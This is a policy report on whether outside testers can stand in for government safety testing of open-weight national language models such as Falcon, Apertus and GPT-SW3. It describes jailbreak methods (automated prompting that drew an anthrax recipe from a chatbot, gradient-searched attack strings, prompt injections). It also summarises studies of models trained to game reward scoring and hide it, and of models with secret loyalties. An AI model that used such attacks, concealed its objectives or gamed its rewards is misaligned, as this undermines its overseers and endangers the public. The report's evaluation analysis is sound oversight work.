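# Can independent scrutiny of open-weight national AI models replace government testing?

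## The models, the missing tests and the claim to be judged

A national language model is a text-generating AI system that a state, or its public institutions, builds or sponsors as a national resource. Governments pay for these models mainly because most large models learn chiefly from English text and give little weight to smaller languages, and because a country that rents its AI from a foreign company does not control the terms. Some of these states publish the finished model for anyone to download. Britain and the United States have government offices that test the most capable commercial models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Where no such office tests a national model, the checking is left to interested academics, security companies and civil society groups. This report examines whether that is enough, mainly through Falcon from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Apertus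 from Switzerland and GPT-SW3 from Sweden.

### Three national models

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which does applied research for a government body, the Advanced Technology Research Council. Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary general, also advises the UAE's president. TII launched the Falcon family in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*. TII lists Falcon 40B, with 40 billion parameters, and Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, among its early models. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. TII trained the larger model on 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its list gives no figure for the public money spent on the family.

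TII first competed at the frontier and then moved towards compact, specialised systems, Al Bannai said in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). The Falcon-H1 family runs from 500 million to 34 billion parameters, and the later Falcon-H1-Tiny models go down to 90 million. In January 2026, TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic, in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters (TII, 2026), and Falcon H1R 7B, a model for mathematics, code and reasoning. TII (2026) reports that H1R 7B beats some systems of 32 and 47 billion parameters on benchmarks TII chose. Those are the developer's own figures, but they are a reason not to judge a model's danger by its parameter count.

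According to *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, the newest Falcon models as of 13 November 2026 are Falcon-Emirati, for the Emirati dialect; Falcon-ASR, which turns speech into text; and Falcon-OCR-Arabic, which reads documents. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports that Falcon-Emirati has 7 billion parameters and Falcon-ASR has 1.6 billion.

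Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They released it on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*) in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's work by one specialised processor), according to EPFL's *Apertus*, and the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, contributed money. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecommunications company, joined as a partner. The ETH Board set aside 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028 for the wider Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus among other things, according to PCtipp's *ETH Zürich und EPFL vertiefen Zusammenarbeit für die KI in der Schweiz*.

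The same three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. This version accepts images and audio as well as text, and CSCS (2026) claims it is also better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. Martin Jaggi, who leads the project with Antoine Bosselut and Imanol Schlag, described it as an update that incorporates feedback on the first release rather than an entirely new model. CSCS did not state the model's size in the announcement. The team has also published Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models, alongside version 1.5. Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

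GPT-SW3 is older and smaller. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built it with the research institute RISE and the research programme WASP. AI Sweden names Vinnova, the government's innovation agency, as the funder. In *GPT-SW3*, Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2024) describe six sizes, from 126 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 320 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and computer code. They used about 560,000 GPU hours on Berzelius, a supercomputer that the Swedish Research Council partly funds. That is a small fraction of the Swiss allotment, which also covers models other than Apertus. After a restricted pre-release, they opened the weights to everyone by May 2024, when they presented the paper. On 13 English-language tests, the largest version averaged 0.497, against 0.516 for DaVinci, a model in OpenAI's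 GPT-3 series, which dates from 2020.

### Weights, data and hosted services

Training a language model produces a file of parameters, or weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Many commercial developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. They filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, and can correct or withdraw the model at any time. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up those controls. Anyone can download the file, run the model offline, train it further, and remove its safeguards, meaning the training or filtering that makes it refuse harmful requests. The publisher can issue a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

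Local control is a large part of the models' appeal. According to CSCS, the canton of Ticino runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive government documents. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs it in its newsroom. When AI Sweden asked organisations to try GPT-SW3 on real work, Ekgren and colleagues found "a tangible need" for models that users can modify and host themselves, even if somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones.

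Outsiders can examine more of a fully open model because its builders also publish the training data or the recipe for assembling it, the code, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Apertus meets this standard. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues contrast it with earlier models whose developers released weights without a reproducible account of the data. Falcon falls between open-weight and fully open. TII publishes weights, a technical report for Falcon H1R and a web-text dataset called RefinedWeb. Its licences range from the permissive Apache 2.0 for Falcon 40B to TII's own terms, which include an acceptable use policy, for several later models. Ekgren and colleagues describe the sources, cleaning and proportions of GPT-SW3's training data in detail, but their release plan covers the weights rather than the data.

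The same model family can also be offered both as a hosted service and as a download. Swisscom hosts Apertus for its business customers, while anyone else can download it. Gulf News reports that TII plans to offer Falcon-Emirati through a platform called Falcon Chat. Unless TII also publishes the weights, outsiders will be able to query the model only through a hosted service, and the argument from openness will not apply to it.

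### What a state test does

State testing is the evaluation of a model by or for a government body, ideally before release. The best-funded example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In one session, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of weaponised anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. This is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

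The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

What these offices do breaks down into five functions, and a substitute for them has to answer for each.

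1. **Testing dangerous capabilities with specialist knowledge.** A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, chiefly in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattack or autonomous action. To judge whether a recipe for anthrax would work, a tester needs someone who understands how people make such weapons, and sometimes needs facts that governments classify. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers also give it versions with reduced safeguards. This helps with elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, so that a low score reflects inability and not refusal.

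2. **Testing before release.** A developer can still retrain, delay or cancel a model that nobody outside the company holds. For open weights this is the last point at which a finding can keep a capability out of circulation.

3. **Testing systematically, and not by the tester's interest.** An office with a mandate can put the same questions to every model and every new version, including the dull ones. A doctoral student or a security firm has other reasons for choosing a target, such as novelty or sales.

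4. **Telling the responsible authorities.** AISI works with Britain's national security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats. A channel of that kind matters most for a finding too dangerous to publish.

5. **Having the means to secure a change.** AISI passes its findings to the developers, who repair the fault and report back. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said of the companies that "they actually strengthen their system with us".

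Neither office performs all five in full. AISI does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, so its influence depends on developers' willingness to listen. Its access to models depends on both developers and the US government. In September 2026 AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers pending an American review. By October AISI was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. CAISI was to receive only about $10 million in 2026. Independent scrutiny therefore has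 to match offices with limited budgets and no veto, which is easier than matching an ideal regulator.

AISI has to persuade private companies, most of them foreign, but an Emirati, Swiss or Swedish testing office would be examining a model that its own state helped to fund. The state could make further funding conditional on a repair, which is more leverage than AISI has over Anthropic. However, the state's involvement would also give the office a reason to go easy on a prestige project.

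### Government testing in the three countries, November 2026

The Indian Express lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having institutes similar to the British and American ones. The list does not include the UAE, Switzerland or Sweden, but omission from a newspaper's list is weak evidence that a country has no such institute, and drawing that conclusion about the UAE would be misleading.

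The UAE does have a government testing body. On 4 May 2026 its Cyber Security Council, with the companies Cisco and Open Innovation AI, announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab and described it as already operational. According to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026), the lab assesses robustness, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), data leakage, the integrity of model files, the risks of AI agents that use software tools, and compliance with UAE rules. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark. The lab's intended clients include developers in the UAE who want to show, before going to market, that their models meet national requirements, and TII could be one of them.

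The announcement does not mention Falcon or address whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Most of the listed checks concern whether an attacker could subvert a system that a bank or ministry uses, rather than whether the model would make its user more dangerous. The exception is the work on agents, which touches on autonomous action. The announcement also does not describe certification as a condition for publishing weights. Zawya's *UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority* reported that the UAE also plans a new data and AI authority, which may bring further change. Five months after the lab opened, Al Bannai, whose council oversees the builder of Falcon, argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe. He called for independent reviews and common benchmarks.

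Sweden has given several public bodies duties close to model testing. On 12 June 2026 the government named the telecoms regulator PTS, the privacy authority, the financial supervisor, the medicines agency and the accreditation board as national authorities under the EU's AI Act (Regeringskansliet, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026). On 9 July it told the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the signals intelligence agency FRA, to coordinate and strengthen cybersecurity work connected with new AI models. Regeringskansliet's summary, *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), presents this as coordination and does not mention evaluating the models. FRA would be a natural choice to run classified testing if Sweden wanted it.

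RISE offers "AI sandboxes", which Evertiq's *RISE erbjuder AI-sandlådor för test av känslig data* (2026) describes as closed environments where public agencies and companies can try open models on sensitive information, without an internet connection if necessary. The sandboxes are meant to let an organisation use its own data safely, and they do not test what a model could do if someone misused it. RISE also helped to build GPT-SW3, so it could not count as an independent tester of that model.

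Switzerland's official activity is diplomatic. In October 2026, members of parliament proposed motions that would commit the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to seek common minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models and to support an international network for independent evaluation and verification. The Federal Council is ready to accept them, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, and the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, votes next. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* reported that Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, had said in July that he wanted "minimal" international governance and a certification scheme for companies. Neither article mentions a Swiss office that currently tests models.

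As of mid-November 2026, the UAE has a state laboratory for AI security but has announced no programme on weapons or offensive cyber capabilities. Public statements from Sweden and Switzerland suggest that neither country has a testing body. This evidence is indirect, and a ministry or security service could test a freely downloadable model without telling anyone. But without an announcement, the public has no published state result to rely on.

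### The claim that openness supplies the check

The builders of all three models connect openness with trust. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* that "by releasing Falcon models openly, we support transparency, collaboration and accessibility". The article adds that open release "allows for extensive community testing and iterative improvement". The institutions behind Apertus present full openness as supporting "transparency, accountability and organisations' governance and compliance efforts", in the words of CSCS. Ekgren and colleagues list "open validation of model capacities" among their reasons for building a Nordic model.

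One can build a strong argument for doing without a state test from these statements. Nobody needs permission to examine a published model. The British institute lost access to a closed model when its developer limited access to the United States, but no company or foreign government can take Apertus away from a tester who has already downloaded it. The pool of possible testers is also far larger and more varied than the staff of any office. It includes speakers of Romansh and Emirati Arabic, weapons specialists, professional hackers and people who dislike the government that paid for the model, so one tester may notice what another misses. Anyone can repeat a published test on the same file and expose a mistake, whereas the public has to take a classified result on trust. With a fully open model, testers can even search the training data for the source of a worrying ability. Outsiders also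 don't answer to the state that sponsors the model, so they avoid the conflict of interest that a national testing office would have. On this view, many testers, each doing a small part for their own reasons, can together do the work of one office more openly.

Some evidence suggests that the exchange works in practice. EPFL invited developers to test the first Apertus at hackathons and send comments, and the team says it used their feedback in version 1.5. A sponsor that uses outsiders' feedback gives them some of the influence that AISI has with the companies it tests.

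The builders, however, claim less than the argument requires. They say that openness supports accountability, but they don't claim in any of the statements above that it makes government testing unnecessary. Their examples of checking are mostly about quality, such as whether a model handles a language well, suits a business or respects copyright. Ekgren and colleagues regard talk of apocalyptic risk from language models as "poorly nuanced and greatly exaggerated". They expect open development to counter two other dangers, the concentration of power in a few companies and inflated expectations of models that nobody outside can inspect. A community that validates a model for those purposes may never test how it answers questions about anthrax.

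The stronger claim requires outsiders to actually test the models, whereas the builders claim only that they can. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone test it for dangerous capabilities, but it does not ensure that anyone will pay a virologist to do so or choose a neglected model over a fashionable one, and it does not oblige a ministry to read the results. Outside testing also normally happens after publication, so it has no direct equivalent to a government test before release unless the builders give selected outsiders early access.

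## What outsiders can examine once the weights are public

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what its builder publishes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probability for each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole model, including the weights, and lets the tester train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the builder made and deployed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

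Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, meaning they can inspect and modify its weights. The publisher of a fully open model also releases much of the outside-the-box material, such as training data and code.

### What each level makes possible

A tester working through an interface can set the model an exam, write prompts by hand, or have a program generate thousands of them, as AISI did in its anthrax session. Such tests can find faults but cannot prove there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. The tester also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a separate filter in front of it.

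With the weights, a tester can run the model without any filter and calculate how each change to the input would affect the answer. This allows a more powerful search for jailbreaks. The tester adds a string of characters to a harmful request, calculates which substitutions would make a compliant answer more likely, makes them and repeats. The final string often looks like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from running this search on an open model and using the resulting strings on the closed ones.

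The weights also let a tester examine a model's internal representations. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask questions has to look for a slant in the answers, while one with the weights can check whether a simple classifier can identify users as conservative or liberal from the model's internal activity. If it can't, there is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics. A tester can also use the weights to retrain the model, for instance to measure abilities that its safeguards hide.

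Outsiders can use intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to find out when it learned to do something. For example, a tester can put the same questions about toxins to each copy and find the stretch of training in which the score rose. With only the final weights, the tester can establish that the model answers these questions well, but not when it learned to. Comparing earlier and later versions also helps outsiders judge whether a developer's repair removed a fault or only hid it.

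If the score rose between two checkpoints, a tester with the training data can look for the cause in the text that the model processed between them. The tester can also check whether the training text included a benchmark's questions, in which case a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Casper and colleagues cite two audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had missed in widely used datasets. With the training code as well, an outsider can remove a suspect portion of the data, retrain the model and see whether the ability disappears. Few outsiders have enough computing time to do this for the full Apertus, but a university group could try it on a much smaller model.

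### The argument over deeper access

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than questions alone, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including ones written by hand. They also call deep access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, because auditors who have it can still have poor incentives.

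In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who audits algorithms commercially without seeing inside them, soon objected that the paper was written by academics about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the auditor can observe what the system would do in practice, but leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

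In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train chatbots, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model itself and a sample of its training data, and all three found the answer by tracking down the small part of the data that described the scoring errors. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

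One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes, according to Anthropic's summary of the exercise (2025). That researcher used a tool for reading the model's internal activity, but a simple search of the training data would have found the same documents. The experiment therefore shows the value of access to data more clearly than the value of access to weights. It was also small, and the fault had an unusually clear-cut cause. Real faults may come from influences scattered throughout the training set. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

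The second experiment was larger and gave the sceptics some support. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues class it as a black-box tool. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but often did nothing or made results worse on harder ones.

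The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human expert might make better use of the internal tools. The hidden behaviours were also habits and loyalties rather than dangerous capabilities. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that more access always means more findings.

Outsiders can use every black-box and internal method on an open-weight model, so they do not have to settle this argument before they start. They also control the exact text that enters the model, which the best AuditBench tool requires and a commercial chat service may not allow. The choice matters far more for closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to their internals, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

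### Where the three models stand

The European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit project at Radboud University in the Netherlands, records what developers publish. The table draws on its entries for Apertus, Falcon and GPT-SW3, each of which covers one version of the model.

| | Apertus 70B (2025) | Falcon-H1 34B | GPT-SW3 6.7B v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published | Published |
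| Intermediate checkpoints | Published | None listed | None listed |
| Training data | Published and documented | Small sample | Described in detail |
| Training code | Published | None found | Public general-purpose framework |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | TII's own | AI Sweden's own |

The data and checkpoint tests described above are therefore possible on Apertus. On Falcon-H1 and GPT-SW3, outsiders must infer most of what the training data contained. According to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model focused on transparency*, the Apertus team also released its data preparation scripts and evaluation tools, so outsiders can rerun the team's own tests before designing new ones. During training, the team hid some tokens from the learning process to stop the model memorising passages word for word. Outsiders with the training text can check systematically how well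 that worked.

The European Open Source AI Index's August 2026 list places Apertus second, GPT-SW3 39th and Falcon 84th out of 123 entries. The list appears to run from most to least open, since the last entry is Proton's assistant Lumo, which the index's commentary calls the least open system it has ever added. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the index still rates the first Apertus rather than version 1.5, and its GPT-SW3 entry records no paper or hardware information, although Ekgren and colleagues published both in 2024.

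The licences restrict testing very little. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading falsehoods to harm people, and harassing people. None of these rules prohibits safety tests, but the policy does not expressly protect testers. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* criticises TII for terms that break the open-source standard, which matters more to companies building products than to evaluators. GPT-SW3 has a modified Responsible AI License, a type of licence that permits free use except for listed harmful purposes.

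Apertus has the least restrictive licence, but its builders attach a use policy to the download. Contributors to the Open Source Initiative's forum noted that users must agree to cover ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. That condition might deter a small charity. One contributor argued that anyone who receives a copy passed on under Apache 2.0 needs to follow only that licence.

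The same policy recommends an output filter. The builders promise a regularly updated file of codes that correspond to personal data people have asked them to delete. Users can apply the file to remove those details from the model's answers, but nobody enforces this. Two testers checking Apertus for privacy leaks could get different results because only one had installed the file, so a careful report has to state which version of the filter, if any, the tester used.

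### Repeating a test

Downloaded weights don't change, so researchers can repeat a test on the same model. Two laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If they then use the same prompts and settings, they can expect closely matching results, apart from small differences caused by hardware and software. With a hosted model, a researcher who repeats a test and gets a different result may not know whether the first test was wrong or the company had updated the model without changing its name.

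In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider lasting access to the same model important for independent replication. Such access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise ask evaluators to tie their results to a fixed version. The drawback is that each new version needs its own tests, because a result for the first Apertus does not automatically hold for Apertus 1.5.

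Testers also don't need an account with the developer. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe hosted models risk losing access or facing legal threats. TII has no such power over a university that runs Falcon on its own computers.

### What the hardware costs

Builders usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 180 billion parameters takes up about 360 gigabytes (GB). To run at normal speed, the whole model has to fit in the memory of the accelerators (GPUs and similar processors). Many data-centre accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have 80 GB each. GPT-SW3 40B's parameters would fill one of these exactly, but the model also needs working space for the text it is processing, so in practice it needs two.

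The table shows the cost of a week's continuous use, assuming a rental price of $3 per accelerator per hour. Actual prices differ between providers and change quickly.

| Model | Memory for weights | 80 GB accelerators | One week at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 360 GB | 8 | $4,032 |
| Apertus 70B | 140 GB | 2 | $1,008 |
| GPT-SW3 40B | 80 GB | 2 | $1,008 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 68 GB | 1 | $504 |

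Five accelerators could barely hold Falcon 180B, but providers commonly rent them out in groups of eight. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the memory for Apertus 70B to 35 GB, which fits on a single accelerator. The tester would then examine a compressed copy, which may behave slightly differently from the published model. Apertus 8B needs only 16 GB and runs on a good gaming computer.

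Retraining takes more hardware. A standard method that adjusts every parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 1,120 GB for Apertus 70B, which requires at least 14 accelerators. A method that needs less memory leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to build their hidden-behaviour models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model the same size as Apertus 70B.

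A security company or a funded university group can afford all of this, and a doctoral student can probably afford a week with Apertus 70B. For most serious tests, a specialist's salary will cost more than the machines. The barrier is higher in poorer countries. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

They also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing and model access were never more than partly independent. Similarly, a Swiss group that tested Apertus on CSCS machines would depend on one of the model's builders, though it could avoid this by renting computing time elsewhere.

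### What publication leaves hidden

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to a model, information about it, and time to test it. Once an open-weight model is published, outsiders have the deepest access to it and no deadline. By comparison, AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But outsiders have less information than they would at the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose, which combines full access to the model with comprehensive information, including the developer's internal test results and details of its safeguards.

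Even a fully open release may omit some of the tests that the builders ran. Without them, outsiders may repeat the same work, and they cannot tell whether the builders knew of a problem when they released the model.

Outsiders also cannot see how people use the model. When the canton of Ticino translates documents with Apertus on its own machines, the record of those requests stays with the canton. For copies that run offline, even the builders have no central log showing how often people try to misuse the model. A state testing office would have the same difficulty.

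Private modifications are equally hard to trace. The index lists Claire, a French model that OpenLLM-France built on Falcon 7B, because its makers published it. Someone who retrained Falcon to write malicious code and kept the result private would leave no public trace.

Finally, the published model may be only one part of the product that citizens use. Falcon H1 is built into TAMM, the UAE's public-services app, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Falcon H1 Tops Counterpoint’s Sovereign AI index*. The operator of such an app normally adds a system prompt, or standing instructions to the model, and may add filters or connect the model to databases. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) groups these components and the usage logs as the "deployment surface", which an investigator can have without the weights, or lack while having the weights. Someone who downloads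 Falcon H1 can study the model in detail and still not know how TAMM would answer a particular request. To find out, outsiders have to test the app through its public interface or persuade its operator to share the configuration, whereas a state office with legal powers could demand the configuration.

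## What outsiders have tested so far

There appears to be no central register, so it is hard to tell how many outsiders have tested the three models. Anyone who wants to rely on their results has to collect them from research papers, company blogs, vulnerability databases and audit sites. Many of the results cover only one version of one model.

### How to build an inventory

The search should start from exact version names, because "Falcon" alone could mean any of a family of models. The best search terms are the developers' own file names, such as Apertus-70B-Instruct-2509 for the larger chat version of September 2025. Other people use looser names. LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, a company's test of the first Apertus, mostly refers to "Swiss LLM" and does not state which of the two sizes the company tested.

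Titles and abstracts are a poor guide to which models a paper covers. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) is about a different small model, but it includes toxicity and bias results for Falcon 7B for comparison. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compares nine models across 24 categories of harm, but it does not include Apertus, GPT-SW3 or even Falcon, which one would expect to find in such a study. Anyone looking for tests of these models therefore has to check the results tables of any paper that compares open models.

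Each entry in the inventory should record who tested which version, what they measured, in which language, with which settings, and how long after release. Release dates need checking because sources can disagree. CSCS announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, but an audit dated 5 August lists its publication date as 14 July, so the audit was completed either 12 or 22 days after release.

The entry should also note the tester's relation to the builder. A developer's own test does not count as independent, however good it is. A test by a rival developer or a company that sells security services does count, but the tester has an interest that the reader should know about. Company and state tests can also occur together. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the developers' technical report on Apertus 1.5, says that they gave early access to Orange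 Cyberdefense Switzerland, a private security company, and to two federal bodies, the Cyber-Defence Campus and Spiez Laboratory. The state was therefore involved to some extent before release, although the report attributes a specific result only to the company.

### The developers' safety scores

The developers' figures are the baseline an outsider would want to check. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the first Apertus on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests in eight areas, including cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the model complies, so lower is safer.

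| Model | Overall | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |

The overall scores match an average in which jailbreaks count five times as much as direct requests. That weighting hurts Apertus, because its builders chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reason that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway, and that whoever offers the model as a service should add filters. They also think heavy safety training makes a model less useful. Apertus 70B still refused direct requests more reliably than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. EuroLLM, another open European model, did much better than both, so openness alone does not explain a score above 30.

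Xu and colleagues report overall scores for version 1.5 of 26.5 for the 8B model and 29.1 for the 70B model. The 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of jailbreak attempts.

The builders of the first Apertus also ran LinguaSafe, a benchmark covering five kinds of harm in 12 languages. They weighted the answers by severity, and lower scores are again better. Apertus 70B scored between 38.14, for crime in Vietnamese, and 57.76, for fairness in English. The kind of harm made more difference than the language, and English was not consistently the safest. None of Switzerland's four national languages is among the 12, which are Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tests fall well short of covering all the languages in the training data, and they list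 faults they found in LinguaSafe.

TII has published a comparable baseline for one recent Falcon model. According to *Falcon-H1R* (2026), the developers gave the 7B reasoning model 81,970 prompts from several public safety collections and had an automated classifier judge the results. The classifier rated 98.19% of the final answers safe, or all but about 1,500. It rated only 92.60% safe for the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read. However, a classifier may flag reasoning that only discusses a harmful request before refusing it, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the reasoning gives away anything useful.

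Neither set of figures can be used to rank Falcon against Apertus, because the developers used different prompts and scoring. An outsider could run the same test on both models, but the search described below found nobody who had. It also found no outside rerun of the HarmBench or LinguaSafe tests on Apertus.

The two Apertus reports contain a discrepancy that such a rerun might explain. ToxiGen, in the version used here, tests whether a model recognises implicitly hateful text, and higher scores are better. The developers reported a score of 80.2 for the first-generation Apertus 8B in 2025, but 70.4 in 2026. The 70B model's score fell from 70.3 to 62.5, while that of Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, from 87.4 to 87.3. Apertus 1.5 8B scores 81.8, which is 11.4 points above the 2026 score for its predecessor but only 1.6 above the 2025 score. A change in the test settings could account for the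 discrepancy, and neither figure is necessarily wrong. But a reader who saw only the second report would think the model had improved much more than the first report suggests.

### Outside tests of safety

The earliest outside result, from August 2023, concerns Falcon. *Falcon-40b-instruct is susceptible to hypothetical response jailbreak attack* (drhyrum, 2023) reports that the model answered a reworded request after refusing the direct version. A user posted the report to the AI risk database of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The entry includes only one example, in English, and no response from TII. It shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often.

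The entry is more careful than many informal reports in that drhyrum recorded the settings and the chat page's system prompt, which told Falcon never to decline a question. The same weights might have produced a refusal with a different system prompt.

*BTLM-3B-8K* reported results for Falcon 7B a month later. BTLM, a model with 3 billion parameters, produced less toxic text than Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, but more than two other models in the comparison. BTLM and Falcon 7B scored similarly on a test of social stereotypes. The testers had a reason to favour BTLM because they developed it, although they also published comparisons in which it did worse. They tested what the models write by default, so the results have little bearing on deliberate misuse.

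Both results date from Falcon's first year. We found no outside safety tests of the 2025 and 2026 versions, which include the H1 family, the Arabic models and the reasoning model.

LatticeFlow AI published its test of Apertus on the day of the model's release, 2 September 2025, and called it the first independent evaluation. The company sent the model jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes. Apertus rejected at most 21.2% of them, which the company described as typical of open models. The company then placed freely available and commercial filters, called guardrails, in front of the model. The best result was a 99% rejection rate, with almost no effect on ordinary service.

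The company's 21.2% means that nearly four in five of its attacks succeeded, whereas the developers reported that 36.2% of human-written jailbreaks in HarmBench succeeded against Apertus 70B. The two tests used different attacks, so neither confirms or refutes the other. The company's figure is consistent with the developers' stated decision to leave jailbreak resistance to guardrails.

LatticeFlow AI has a commercial interest in both halves of its result. It wrote its post for businesses considering Apertus and invites them to get in touch. A low score without protection and a high one with it give those businesses a reason to hire a company that assesses protection. This doesn't make the numbers false, but it affected what the company chose to measure. The 99% score is useful to a bank that will run Apertus behind a filter, but it doesn't apply to a malicious user, who will run the model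 without one.

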